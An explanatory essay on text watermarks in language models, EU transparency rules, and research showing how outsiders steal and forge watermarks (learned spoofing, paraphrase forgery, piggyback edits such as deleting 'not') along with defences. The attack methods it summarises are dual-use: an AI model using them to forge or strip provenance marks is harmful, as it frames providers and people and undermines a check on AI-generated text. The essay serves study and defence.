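# Forged text watermarks and the case against making watermarking mandatory

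## How text watermarks work and where the law requires them

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. A secret number, called the key, determines the pattern, and normally only the provider, the company that offers the AI system, has it. A program called a detector uses the key to test whether a text carries the watermark. Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models. Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers to mark the text their systems generate.

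A watermark shows where a text came from only if the provider's own model put it there. Suppose someone writes instructions for making a poison, works a provider's watermark into the wording and posts the result anonymously. A journalist runs the detector, gets a match, and reports that the company's chatbot hands out recipes for poison, though the chatbot had no part in writing them. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, warns that malicious users could produce harmful content and pin it on the provider. Private people could suffer too, if someone with a grudge reworded a colleague's honest report so that it carried a chatbot's mark. Research papers call this kind of forgery spoofing, and researchers have managed it against some watermarks.

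### The green list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. It rarely matters to the reader which of the two likely words appears, so a watermark can influence the choice.

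The easiest design to follow is the green list, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each draw, the software feeds the previous token and the key into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that output to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma), on a green list of favoured tokens and the rest on a red list. It then adds a constant, δ (delta), to the raw score of every green token and draws the next token. Because the split depends on the previous token, a word that is green in one place may be red in the next sentence.

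How much this changes the choice of token depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across the candidates. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against an equally likely red one rise about 7.4-fold. If all tokens were equally likely and γ were 0.25, the green share of picks would rise from 25% to about 71%. But after "Barack", nearly all the probability is on "Obama", so it will be picked whichever list it is on. Open-ended prose can therefore carry a strong watermark, while stock phrases and memorised passages carry hardly any.

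Detection does not need the model. A detector with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the tokens are on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green a share γ of the time, give or take some luck, and the test measures how far the count lies beyond luck:

z = (g − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and L is the length of the text in tokens. The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

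In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, an average of 50 tokens would be on the green list by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80 green tokens, the surplus is 30 and z is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z > 4, which a text of this length reaches at 75 green tokens. They put the false positive rate at that threshold at 3 in 100,000, so a detector that checked a million unmarked and untampered texts would wrongly flag about 30. When they generated marked passages of 200 tokens with a small open model, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the test caught 98.4% of them.

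The mark also survives a fair amount of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict version of the design that splits the vocabulary in half and bans red tokens outright. Suppose an editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000. Each change can turn at most two tokens red: the changed token and the next one, whose list depends on it. In the worst case, 600 tokens are still green, compared with the 500 expected by chance, and z is still about 6.3.

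### What the probability means

The count of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, which puts the probability of getting 80 or more by chance at about one in 450,000. The bell curve only approximates that distribution, and it understates the probability, giving about one in two million for a z of 4.9 or more. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also cautions that detection by z-score produces more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition can inflate the count as well. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that contains "Barack Obama" forty times gets forty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

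Better arithmetic can deal with these problems but not with forgery. The test tries to reject the hypothesis that the text arose with "no knowledge of the red list rule", and a high score is good evidence against that hypothesis. Ordinarily, only the provider's model applies the rule, so people conclude that the model wrote the text without noticing that they have made an extra assumption. That assumption fails when someone who has learned part of the rule deliberately chooses words that raise the score. The one-in-two-million figure is how often ordinary text would score that high by accident, so it doesn't apply to text written to score high.

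A stricter threshold does not help much either. At z > 6, accidental matches become extremely rare, but the forger needs only 87 green tokens out of 200 instead of 75. A provider could therefore publish an accurate and very low false positive rate while its detector still matches texts that its model never produced. The rate is also not the probability that an accused company or student is innocent.

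### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

The watermarks in Gemini and Claude are of a different kind. The green list changes the model's probabilities, which slightly lowers the quality of the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can leave those probabilities unchanged and steer only the random draw. Anthropic compares the idea to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are in practice as random as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence in a record of the game.

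The software draws each token by running a knockout tournament. It combines the key with the last few tokens (four, in the published experiments) to produce a seed, which it uses to assign every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The software then draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared using the next round's scores, until one candidate remains and becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds.

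A single round with two words shows why this leaves a trace. Suppose the model rates "overcast" and "grey" as equally likely. Half the time the two candidates are the same word, and the winner scores 1 with probability one half. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, so the probability is three quarters. Over many draws the winners average 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. Each word still comes up half the time, because the seed is as likely to favour one as the other. If the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are always the same and the average stays at 0.5, so the detector can't distinguish marked text from unmarked.

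The detector recomputes the scores with the key and averages them over the whole text. Like the green-list detector, it works better on longer texts and on texts where the model had real choices between words. It also has the same limitation, because a high average shows that the words fit the key but doesn't prove that the model wrote them. Dathathri and colleagues list spoofing among the weaknesses of this type of watermark.

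Google tested the method on live traffic before adopting it. Across roughly 20 million Gemini responses, half of them watermarked, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, neither statistically significant. Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026. Every Claude model launched since 2 August has carried the watermark from its first day. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to confine it to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed many older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3. The watermark may be unreliable for six of those older models if a developer changes the settings that control the random draw.

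### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

The legal duty comes from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 50*, providers must ensure that the synthetic audio, images, video and text from their systems carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the article does not mention watermarks or any other technique. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and source code and very short strings of characters are exempt, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

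The law exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. In practice the exemption may not keep marks off human writing, because Anthropic applies its watermark at the level of the model, so it appears wherever Claude chooses words, whether or not the law requires it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of press officers who draft a release themselves, have Claude clean it up or translate it, and end up with an AI signature on the document. This worry seems overstated for light proofreading, since, as Anthropic points out, a few corrected commas and verbs can carry almost no watermark. It is well founded for translation, where Claude chooses every word. Anthropic also concedes that a detected mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so a mark can mislead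 even when nobody has forged it. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that people may take any mark as a sign that the human author did something wrong.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers practical detail on how to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary, and the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while everyone else has to prove that their own measures are good enough. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. By 18 November there were 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft,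 Mistral and OpenAI among them.

The Code normally requires an image, a recording or a PDF to carry both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata, a label inside the file that records its AI origin. A forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, and checking the signature reveals tampering with the signed content. Free-form text, meaning the bare characters that people paste into an email or a web form, has nowhere to hold such a label, so the Code requires only a watermark for free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

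Two hundred tokens is not much to go on, and the Code itself allows that reliability may be lower at such lengths. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured how much lower, using the public implementation of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%, which is already some 300 times more lenient than the green-list threshold of z > 4. At 200 tokens it caught 39% of the marked prose on each model, and at 400 tokens between 56% and 59%. On code it did barely better than chance. (Nemecek and colleagues treat that as a shortfall against the legal duty, but on the Commission's reading source code is exempt.)

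Those figures come from a simple scoring method on small models, and the detectors that Google and Anthropic run may do better. Outsiders cannot tell, because neither company has published how it calibrates its detector. The Code requires signatories to measure their error rates on varied material and to test whether their marks withstand malicious copying. It sets no maximum error rate, and it lets providers use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. If a detector accepts a copied mark on a pasted paragraph, the text has no signed label that could contradict it.

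## How outsiders can copy a watermark onto other text

An outsider can learn to copy a watermark through watermark stealing, which means studying a model's outputs to learn an approximation of the secret pattern without obtaining the key. Forgery makes a detector attribute to the model a text that the model did not write in that form. *MarkSec* (2026), a comparison of attacks on watermarks, says forgery usually depends on stealing, since the forger has to reproduce enough of the signal to set off the detector. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exception called piggyback spoofing, in which the forger slips false or harmful content into text that the model really wrote and leaves the mark intact. Stealing also helps with scrubbing, which removes the watermark from marked text so that it passes for human writing.

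A forged match looks the same as a false positive in a detector's output. But false positives occur at a known rate. If a university checks 50,000 essays written without AI and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the university can expect about 50 false positives and plan for them. Forgeries have no predictable rate because the forger chooses the victim, the text and the timing, and may do nothing for a year and then post a thousand forgeries in a day.

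Testing more of a suspect's work doesn't help much either. A second match would normally be strong evidence, because an honest student who has one essay match by chance is very unlikely to have another, but a forger can produce as many matches as they need to support the accusation.

### Why the pattern leaks

The same key and previous token must give the same green list every time so that the detector can rebuild it. Anyone who collects enough of the model's text will therefore see the same token preferences repeatedly.

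Suppose an unmarked model follows "very" with "cold" 10% of the time, and green words hold a quarter of the probability at that point. With a watermark of γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the model will write "cold" about 28% of the time if it is green after "very", and about 4% if it is red. A single sentence wouldn't reveal this, but over 100 occurrences of "very", "cold" should appear about 10 times in unmarked text and either 28 or 4 times in marked text. Chance typically shifts the unmarked count by only about 3, so the cases are fairly easy to tell apart.

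The provider can make the pattern recur less often by having the green list depend on more of the preceding tokens. If the list depends only on the previous token, it recurs whenever that token does, and "the" appears every few lines. If it depends on the previous three, all three must recur together, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion combinations, most of which an outsider will never see. But as Carmona and colleagues point out, an edit to any one of those tokens changes the list, so paraphrasing erases more of the watermark. Designers who want a watermark that survives rewording therefore tend to make the list depend on fewer tokens, which gives outsiders more repetitions to learn from. One such scheme, Unigram, uses a single green list throughout.

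### Why a rough estimate is enough

A forger would need an enormous amount of text to learn the whole pattern exactly, but part of the pattern is enough. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be on the green list by chance. A detector set to one false positive in 1,000 reports a watermark at about 69 green tokens, or 35% of the text instead of 25%. The forger therefore needs about 19 more green tokens than expected by chance.

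A forger can expect to reach the threshold in a 200-token text by guessing at only half the positions, even if just 44% of those guesses are green. The guessed half would contain about 44 green tokens. The other half would contain about 25, because a token has a 25% chance of being green, which brings the total to 69.

Longer texts are easier to forge, because a small surplus of green tokens is less likely to occur by chance in a longer text. At 450 tokens, a green share of about 31% is enough to trigger a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, and 35% is enough for a rate of one in a million. The provider could require a much higher green share, but the detector would then miss many genuine watermarked texts, since factual and edited passages also have lower shares.

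### The ETH Zurich experiments

In an early study, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues queried a small watermarked model a million times to estimate the green lists that follow 181 common English words. They then built a tool with which a person could manually write text that the detector accepted as watermarked. Research on automated forgery began with *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich, presented at the ICML conference.

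The attacker knew the watermark's design but had neither the key nor access to the detector, and saw only the marked model's finished answers. The targets were open Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers had watermarked themselves. The attacker collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. About 10,000 would have worked nearly as well. A second, unmarked model then wrote new texts of about 450 tokens, with a bias towards words that the target seemed to favour. The prompts for these texts came from different collections than those used for learning, so the attacker could not succeed by repeating memorised passages.

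Forging a watermark would be much easier if the text could be gibberish, so Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if it met two conditions. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 had to flag the text as watermarked, and GPT-4 had to grade it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. The quality requirement excluded, for example, a rant about pouring milk before cereal that kept repeating "the most incredible thing".

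The GPT-4 quality filter was lenient. One forged email, which asks the city of Berkeley for a refund for a boring basketball camp, scored 9 even though a stray half-sentence about the budget follows the signature. Another text wrongly said that Netflix had physical storefronts when it rented DVDs by post, yet it got full marks for accuracy. The forgeries are readable, but a careful editor would want to fix some of them.

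The main target was a scheme called SelfHash, which researchers had considered the safest of its class. Forgeries written with Mistral-7B, a small open model, succeeded over 80% of the time on average, and 96% or 97% of the time for fake news articles. Success rates for other writing models ranged from 55% to 95% across the main tests. Even when the detector allowed only one false positive in a million, Mistral's forgeries succeeded between 64% and 79% of the time. This fits the arithmetic above, since a text that scores well above the looser threshold will often pass the stricter one too.

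A variant whose list depends on all three preceding tokens together was harder to forge, as expected from the argument about repetition. When Mistral wrote the forgeries on ordinary writing prompts, 54% succeeded against the smaller target and 77% against the larger. With the three other writing models, the rate against the larger target was 22% to 58%. The attack was designed partly around SelfHash, so a forger who specialised in the harder variant might do better.

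Harmful text was no harder to forge. On a set of plainly dangerous requests, success against SelfHash was 83% and 87%, compared with 81% and 86% on ordinary prompts. The larger target refused all of these requests when asked directly, so the detector was attributing to it answers that it would not have given. In one example, the forged text explains how to build a bomb and has a z-score of 6.7, more than twice the detection threshold. Learning the pattern from harmless answers was enough because the green lists depend on the neighbouring words, whatever the topic. A forger does need a writing model that will answer harmful requests. Mistral refused only 4% of them, while the other three models generally refused, and the researchers left those three out of this test.

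These experiments used a strong watermark with δ = 4, which raises the odds of a green token about 55-fold, compared with about 7.4-fold at δ = 2. A weaker watermark would bias the text less and would presumably take more queries to steal, but it would also be harder for the provider to detect.

Access to the detector made forgery almost certain to succeed. The attacker wrote five versions of each text and used the detector's yes-or-no answers to choose one, and between 98% and 100% of the chosen texts succeeded. This is roughly the expected result, because if each attempt works 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, all five fail only about three times in 10,000. Without the detector, the attacker's own guess at the best version sometimes made the results worse.

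### Putting the mark on someone else's text

Jovanović and colleagues also started from unmarked text and had a paraphrasing program reword it so that it carried the mark. These attempts succeeded at least 74% of the time against both SelfHash and the basic green-list scheme. This is the attack that should worry people who do their own writing, because a reworded version of their text could be mistaken for a chatbot's.

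The experiment shows that a forger can produce a watermarked paraphrase of someone's essay, but not that a forger can make the detector flag the essay as the person wrote it. The watermark consists in the choice of words, so nobody, not even the provider with the key, can raise a finished essay's score without changing the wording or adding to it.

Outsiders can also fool a proposed alternative to watermarks, which stores everything a model writes and searches the store for passages with a similar meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a malicious teacher who asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase goes into the store, and the detector then flags the student's original. In their tests this worked every time.

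### Who can be framed

Forgery harms the provider most directly, as in the earlier example of the poison instructions. The company is in an awkward position because the evidence against it comes from its own detector. If forgery became common, people would also stop believing genuine matches, and the watermark would lose its value.

An individual writer is a harder target, because a watermark like the green list indicates only that a particular model was probably involved, not who used it. The forger has to connect the marked text to the victim some other way, such as swapping a file, posting under the victim's name or sending an editor a doctored copy. A victim who still has the original can show that the wording differs, but one who kept no drafts, or can't persuade anyone that the drafts came first, may have to dispute a detector result with reported odds of a thousand to one.

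The third possible victim is a named customer. Some research schemes, called multi-bit watermarks, hide a message in the text as well as a mark. The message is typically the identifier of the account that requested the text, so that harmful text can be traced to the person responsible. A forged message would point to somebody else. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) raised this danger, and *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) showed that it is real under fairly generous assumptions.

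Researchers attacked five schemes in which the customer's identifier helps determine the favoured words. Attackers can often work out which words a stranger's account would favour by comparing the words favoured by several accounts of their own. Against a scheme called MPAC, eight cooperating accounts were enough to make every rewritten text point to a chosen identifier out of 256 possible ones. With twelve accounts and 65,536 possible identifiers, 96% to 99% of the texts did. AI judges rated the rewritten texts' faithfulness to the original at 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases.

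The attackers also needed an unmarked copy of the model and its full list of probabilities for each next token, so for a closed model the danger comes mainly from insiders. All the accounts in the experiments were simulated. Batorski and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a decoded identifier as conclusive evidence on its own. According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so a forged one can't be used to identify a customer's account, though it can still embarrass Anthropic.

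### How far the 2024 result reaches

The ETH Zurich paper initially caused some alarm. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that such attacks make watermarks useless. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, one of the researchers behind the 2023 proof of concept, told the magazine that the work showed the need for caution before using these detectors on a large scale. Jovanović still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI text: "If it’s better than nothing, it is still useful." The paper also expresses optimism that researchers can design sturdier schemes.

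A watermark that outsiders can forge for $42 is still good evidence where nobody has a motive to forge it, such as when a company filters its own model's output from its training data. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute, where someone may well have one.

In 2024 the researchers knew of no text watermark in active use, so they had no one to notify and no live system to test. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark their text, according to Carmona and colleagues. The attacker in the 2024 paper also knew every detail of the watermark except the key. This is a standard assumption in security research, but outsiders know less than that about Claude's watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens its watermark uses or how it manages its keys. Such secrecy may only delay attackers, because later attacks work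 on green-list schemes without knowing how the software generates the lists. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) surveys these attacks.

The more important limit is that all five schemes in the 2024 experiments were green-list schemes. The attack relies on some words appearing more often than they should, so it might not work on a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Jovanović and colleagues thought such schemes worth another look for that reason, but they also saw a possible weakness. The probabilities stay the same only on average over all the keys a provider might have chosen, whereas a real provider has to choose particular keys and reuse them.

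## Whether the watermarks in use can be forged, and what guards against it

SynthID-Text has the weakness that Jovanović and colleagues suspected. Until the key changes, the same few preceding tokens always favour the same next words. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely but only "overcast" scores 1 after a particular phrase, a single round of the tournament picks "overcast" three times in four. Anyone who sees that phrase often enough can notice the preference, much as with a green list.

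### The 2024 attack on a copy of SynthID-Text

In December 2024, ETH SRI Lab ran its own attack on a copy of SynthID-Text installed on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When the attack had 30,000 answers to learn from, 4% of its forgeries succeeded, compared with over 80% against the leading green-list schemes. The lab used the same quality requirement and false positive rate (one in 1,000) as the 2024 paper.

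The researchers added SynthID-Text's features to a green-list scheme one at a time to see which helped. Most of the protection came from looking at four preceding tokens instead of three, which cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 15%. Adding the tournament lowered it to 9%, probably because the attack is designed for schemes that give all favoured words the same boost. A rule that switches the watermark off when the same few tokens recur lowered it to 4%, because it leaves the attacker less marked text to learn from.

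Tripling the number of answers to 90,000 brought the success rate back up to 15%. The lab calls this much more costly, but it comes to about $126 at the prices in the 2024 paper. A forger who posted 20 such texts could expect three to match, though without a detector they wouldn't know which. The researchers didn't try to adapt the attack to SynthID-Text, so an attack designed for it might do better. But a detector trained to recognise the watermarked model's output as well as the watermark cut the success rate from 15% to 5%, since a forger normally writes with a different model.

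### Later attacks

An, Park and colleagues (2025) got much higher forgery rates in *DITTO*. Their attack works because a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark. It needs about 10,000 of the target model's outputs, but no detector or knowledge of the scheme. In tests against SynthID-Text on two small Llama models, a detector set to a 1% false positive rate accepted 84% and 89% of the forgeries on creative-writing prompts.

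On book reports, however, the same attack succeeded only 13% and 6% of the time. The detector also accepted 9% and 7% of unmarked models' book reports when no forgery was involved, so the attack added almost nothing. The real false positive rate was therefore well above 1%. The creative-writing result is too large for false positives to explain, but the check on quality was weak. An and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model, and dull or repetitive text can score well on it.

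Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, reran the DITTO attack as a rewriting task and counted a forgery only if it kept the meaning of the original. By that measure, DITTO succeeded 1% to 37% of the time against the basic green-list scheme, depending on the attacker's model. Their new attack learns from just 100 pairs of ordinary texts and watermarked rewrites, again without a detector. With a 4-billion-parameter attacker model, it succeeded 52% to 58% of the time against four green-list schemes, at the z > 4 threshold. It succeeded 62% of the time against permute-and-flip, a scheme that, like SynthID-Text, leaves the word probabilities unchanged on average.

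The 62% rate is the most worrying result for watermarks of this kind, but it looks fragile. The rate was 21% with 50 training pairs and 25% with 200. Huang and colleagues also tuned the attack separately for each scheme. For at least one scheme, they compared settings by how often the detector accepted the result, which a forger without access to a detector couldn't do. SynthID-Text was not among the six schemes they tested.

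*Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (Reynolds, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks another scheme that preserves the model's probabilities, and reports a high success rate on four open models. In the paper's example, the detector gives the forged text a p-value of 0.0002, almost the same as the 0.0001 for genuinely watermarked text. However, the attacker had several advantages: a public detector that returns exact p-values, access to the model's probabilities for its top candidate tokens, and a provider that keeps reusing one sequence of secret numbers.

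Even for green lists, the 2024 result is less general than it looked. *MarkSec* includes a small forgery test on green-list schemes, with detectors calibrated to a 1% false positive rate. An attack called De-Mark, which can query the model and see its token scores, got 98% to 100% of its texts accepted, and 47% to 64% also passed a quality check. The ETH Zurich attack got 0% to 1% accepted. Watermark strength, measured by δ, probably explains much of the gap between this and the original result. The original experiments used δ = 4 and *MarkSec* used δ = 2. An and colleagues, who used δ = 3, saw the ETH Zurich attack succeed 10% to 42% of the time. The models and prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but a provider that keeps its watermark weak seems to be much safer from this particular attack.

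### What is known about the live products

None of these experiments tested Gemini or Claude. ETH SRI Lab looked for a watermark in Google's programming interface for Gemini 1.5 and found no reliable evidence of one, which fits Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website carried it. The lab considered the app and website unsuitable for thousands of similar queries, so it worked on its own copy of the watermark.

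Results from experiments on a copy of a watermark may not hold for the product. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark only as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach". Key management and detector calibration are undisclosed, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't inspect how strongly either company applies its watermark, or whether it switches the watermark off where the next word is very predictable. Some of these settings could make forgery harder than in the experiments, and others could make it easier. For example, a provider that used one key for years would give forgers far more than 90,000 answers to study. On this evidence, a learned forgery of either product's watermark is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

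### Changing a few words of genuine text

Piggyback forgery doesn't require learning the watermark, because changing a few words can reverse the meaning of a genuinely marked text. For example, if a chatbot writes 200 tokens about a mushroom, including "It is not safe to eat", a forger can delete "not".

If 100 of the text's 200 tokens were green at γ = 0.25, its z-score was about 8.2. Deleting one word removes at most one green token and can turn the next one red, because that token now follows a different word. That leaves at least 98 green tokens out of 199 and a z-score of about 7.9 or higher. The detector still reports a match with almost the same confidence, even though the text now recommends a poisonous mushroom. In SynthID-Text, the deletion would affect the scores of the next four tokens instead of one, which is still a small share of the text.

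According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic says that its watermark survives light editing. If so, a forger should be able to change a few words of Claude's output today without removing the watermark, and the same goes for any other watermark that tolerates small changes. This only works for texts that differ by a few words from something the chatbot will write. That rules out most bomb-making instructions, but a forger could still reverse medical advice, alter figures, or insert a real person's name into an unflattering story.

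### Surviving edits and resisting forgery

A watermark that tolerates editing also vouches for the edited text. A simple formula puts numbers on the trade-off between surviving edits and resisting learned forgery. If a watermark depends on h preceding tokens, a token's score survives only if the token itself and the h tokens before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes a random share e of the tokens, the share of scores that survive is

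(1 − e)^(h + 1)

When the editor changes 30% of the tokens, 49% of the scores survive at h = 1 but only 17% at h = 4.

SynthID-Text, with h = 4, is among the harder watermarks to forge, but it is easy to remove. In ETH SRI Lab's tests on texts of about 1,000 tokens, an off-the-shelf paraphraser removed it more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% and 26% for two green-list schemes. For someone worried about false accusations, being hard to forge matters more. It doesn't prevent piggybacking, though, because deleting one word, such as "not", leaves nearly all the scores intact. Making the watermark fragile enough to break after that deletion would also make it break after a typo correction.

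Some designers try to avoid the conflict by tying the watermark to the meaning of the text instead of the exact words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) presents one such scheme, and the 2024 attack produced no useful forgeries against it. The paper warns that this result covers only one attack, which nobody had tailored to the scheme. That caution seems right, since attackers are moving away from fixed methods. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) argues for attacks that adapt their strategy to the watermark and the context.

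### Looking for traces of forgery

A forger who learns from samples knows which tokens are green only for phrases that appeared in the samples. The forger's green tokens therefore tend to fall in common phrases, while the provider's software favours green tokens equally after rare and common ones. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, also from ETH Zurich, bases a statistical test on this difference. The provider measures how closely the green tokens in a suspicious text track the frequency of the phrases around them. Very predictable phrases create some correlation in genuine text too, so the provider also has its model continue the opening of the same text and compares the two results.

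The test needs a lot of text. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forged, it caught between 16% and 62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, depending on the attack and the watermark. It caught 37% to 93% at 1,000 tokens and 91% to 100% at 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 English words. The provider can join several texts from the same source to reach that length, but a single forged email would usually go undetected. ETH SRI Lab later tried the test on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text and found similar detection rates.

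This defence doesn't reduce text quality or require any change to the watermark. It requires the key and access to the model, so in practice the provider has to run it. It targets only learned forgeries, because the provider's own software put the mark in a piggybacked text. Nobody in these experiments tried to evade the test, and the researchers suspect that a forger who learned the pattern adaptively might leave no such traces.

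### More than one key

A provider can also use two keys and choose between them at random for each token, so that a forger has to imitate two overlapping patterns. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, mostly by researchers at Meta, tested this under harsh conditions, with all keys published and a detector that showed every token's score. When forgers rewrote text, adding a second key cut their success rate from 79% to 39% on a green-list scheme and from 21% to 6% on one that preserves the model's probabilities. The success rate changed much less when they swapped individual words. A second key also weakens the signal. Replacing 10% of the words, without any access to the detector, erased the green-list mark from 34% of texts with two keys, compared with 9% with one.

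The Meta researchers' main proposal is to publish one key and keep the other secret. A forger who uses the public detector as a guide raises the public score but not the private one. In genuine text the two scores should be about equal, so the provider can treat a large gap as a sign of tampering.

Researchers tested this defence against attackers who knew about it and tried to do just enough to pass without opening a suspicious gap. When the attackers could see every token's public score, the best of them got 45% of their texts past both checks by swapping words, but only 6% by rewriting. When the public detector gave only a yes or no, they did no better than attackers who had no public detector. The check also caught many forgeries in a split-key version of SynthID-Text that the researchers built, but those attackers were not trying to avoid it.

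Splitting the key does little to stop a forger who learns from the model's outputs, because those outputs carry both patterns equally. In the Meta tests, most of these forgeries passed when the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, but at most 3% passed when it depended on three. The protection therefore came from the longer context rather than the second key.

Replacing the key regularly would limit how much text a forger could collect under any one pattern. This helps only if the provider changes keys faster than forgers can learn them, and 30,000 answers is not many for someone with several accounts. Old texts stay in circulation, so the detector must keep checking retired keys. Twelve keys with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 each would together flag about 1.2% of unwatermarked texts. The provider could tighten every threshold to compensate, but would then miss more text that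 carries its real watermark.

### A durable mark and a fragile one

Guarding against piggybacking requires a way to tell that someone has changed a marked text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a 2026 scheme by Xiaoyan Feng and colleagues that puts two watermarks with separate keys into the same text. One survives editing and the other breaks easily. If both are present, the text is probably as the model wrote it. If only the durable one is left, somebody has probably altered what the model wrote.

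That is useful to anyone deciding whether to blame a provider for a sentence. But the two marks have to share the same word choices, so each is weaker than a single mark would be, and short texts have little room for both. The fragile mark also can't distinguish a forger's changes from a copy editor's. In a long text, deleting a single word may go undetected because it affects only a few scores. The scheme is meant to reveal tampering by people who have no detector to guide them, which is an easier test than the split-key design faced.

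### Signatures

Digital signatures, which the Code of Practice already requires for files such as PDFs, offer the strongest protection against forgery, and that protection doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

Plain text has nowhere to hold a signed label, so some researchers hide the signature in the word choices. Checking it then requires an unbroken stretch of the text to survive, and other designs are impractical for predictable text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* concludes that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Signatures can therefore confirm that a provider issued an exact passage, but a missing signature is very weak evidence that the text came from elsewhere, because ordinary editing or copying also removes it.

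### Checking the provider's records

The provider could also search its records to see whether its model ever produced the disputed text. This works against both kinds of forgery. The records won't contain a learned forgery written with another model, and they will contain the original wording of a piggybacked text, with the "not" still in place. If the forger had asked the chatbot to repeat a prepared text, the records would also include that request.

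The search has to compare exact wording, because a search by meaning is vulnerable to the paraphrasing trick that Sadasivan and colleagues described. This makes it less useful for heavily edited texts. An empty result is also reliable only if the records are complete, and they may leave out deleted conversations and those of customers whose contracts forbid storage.

The main drawback of keeping these records is the loss of privacy. To clear itself of one forged text, the provider would have to keep everything its model writes for everyone, including confidential drafts and answers to medical questions, possibly for years. A match would also identify the account that requested the text, even when the watermark contains nothing about the user. Storing only coded fingerprints of short passages would expose less, but then the provider could confirm a match but couldn't show the original text.

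## Whether a legal duty to watermark invites false attribution

A forged watermark does harm only if people act on it. The argument that a mandate encourages them to do so has four steps:

1. A mandate makes watermarks common and gives them official standing.
2. Outsiders can forge watermarks.
3. Courts, universities and employers will treat a detected mark as proof.
4. A mandate therefore creates a new way to frame people and companies.

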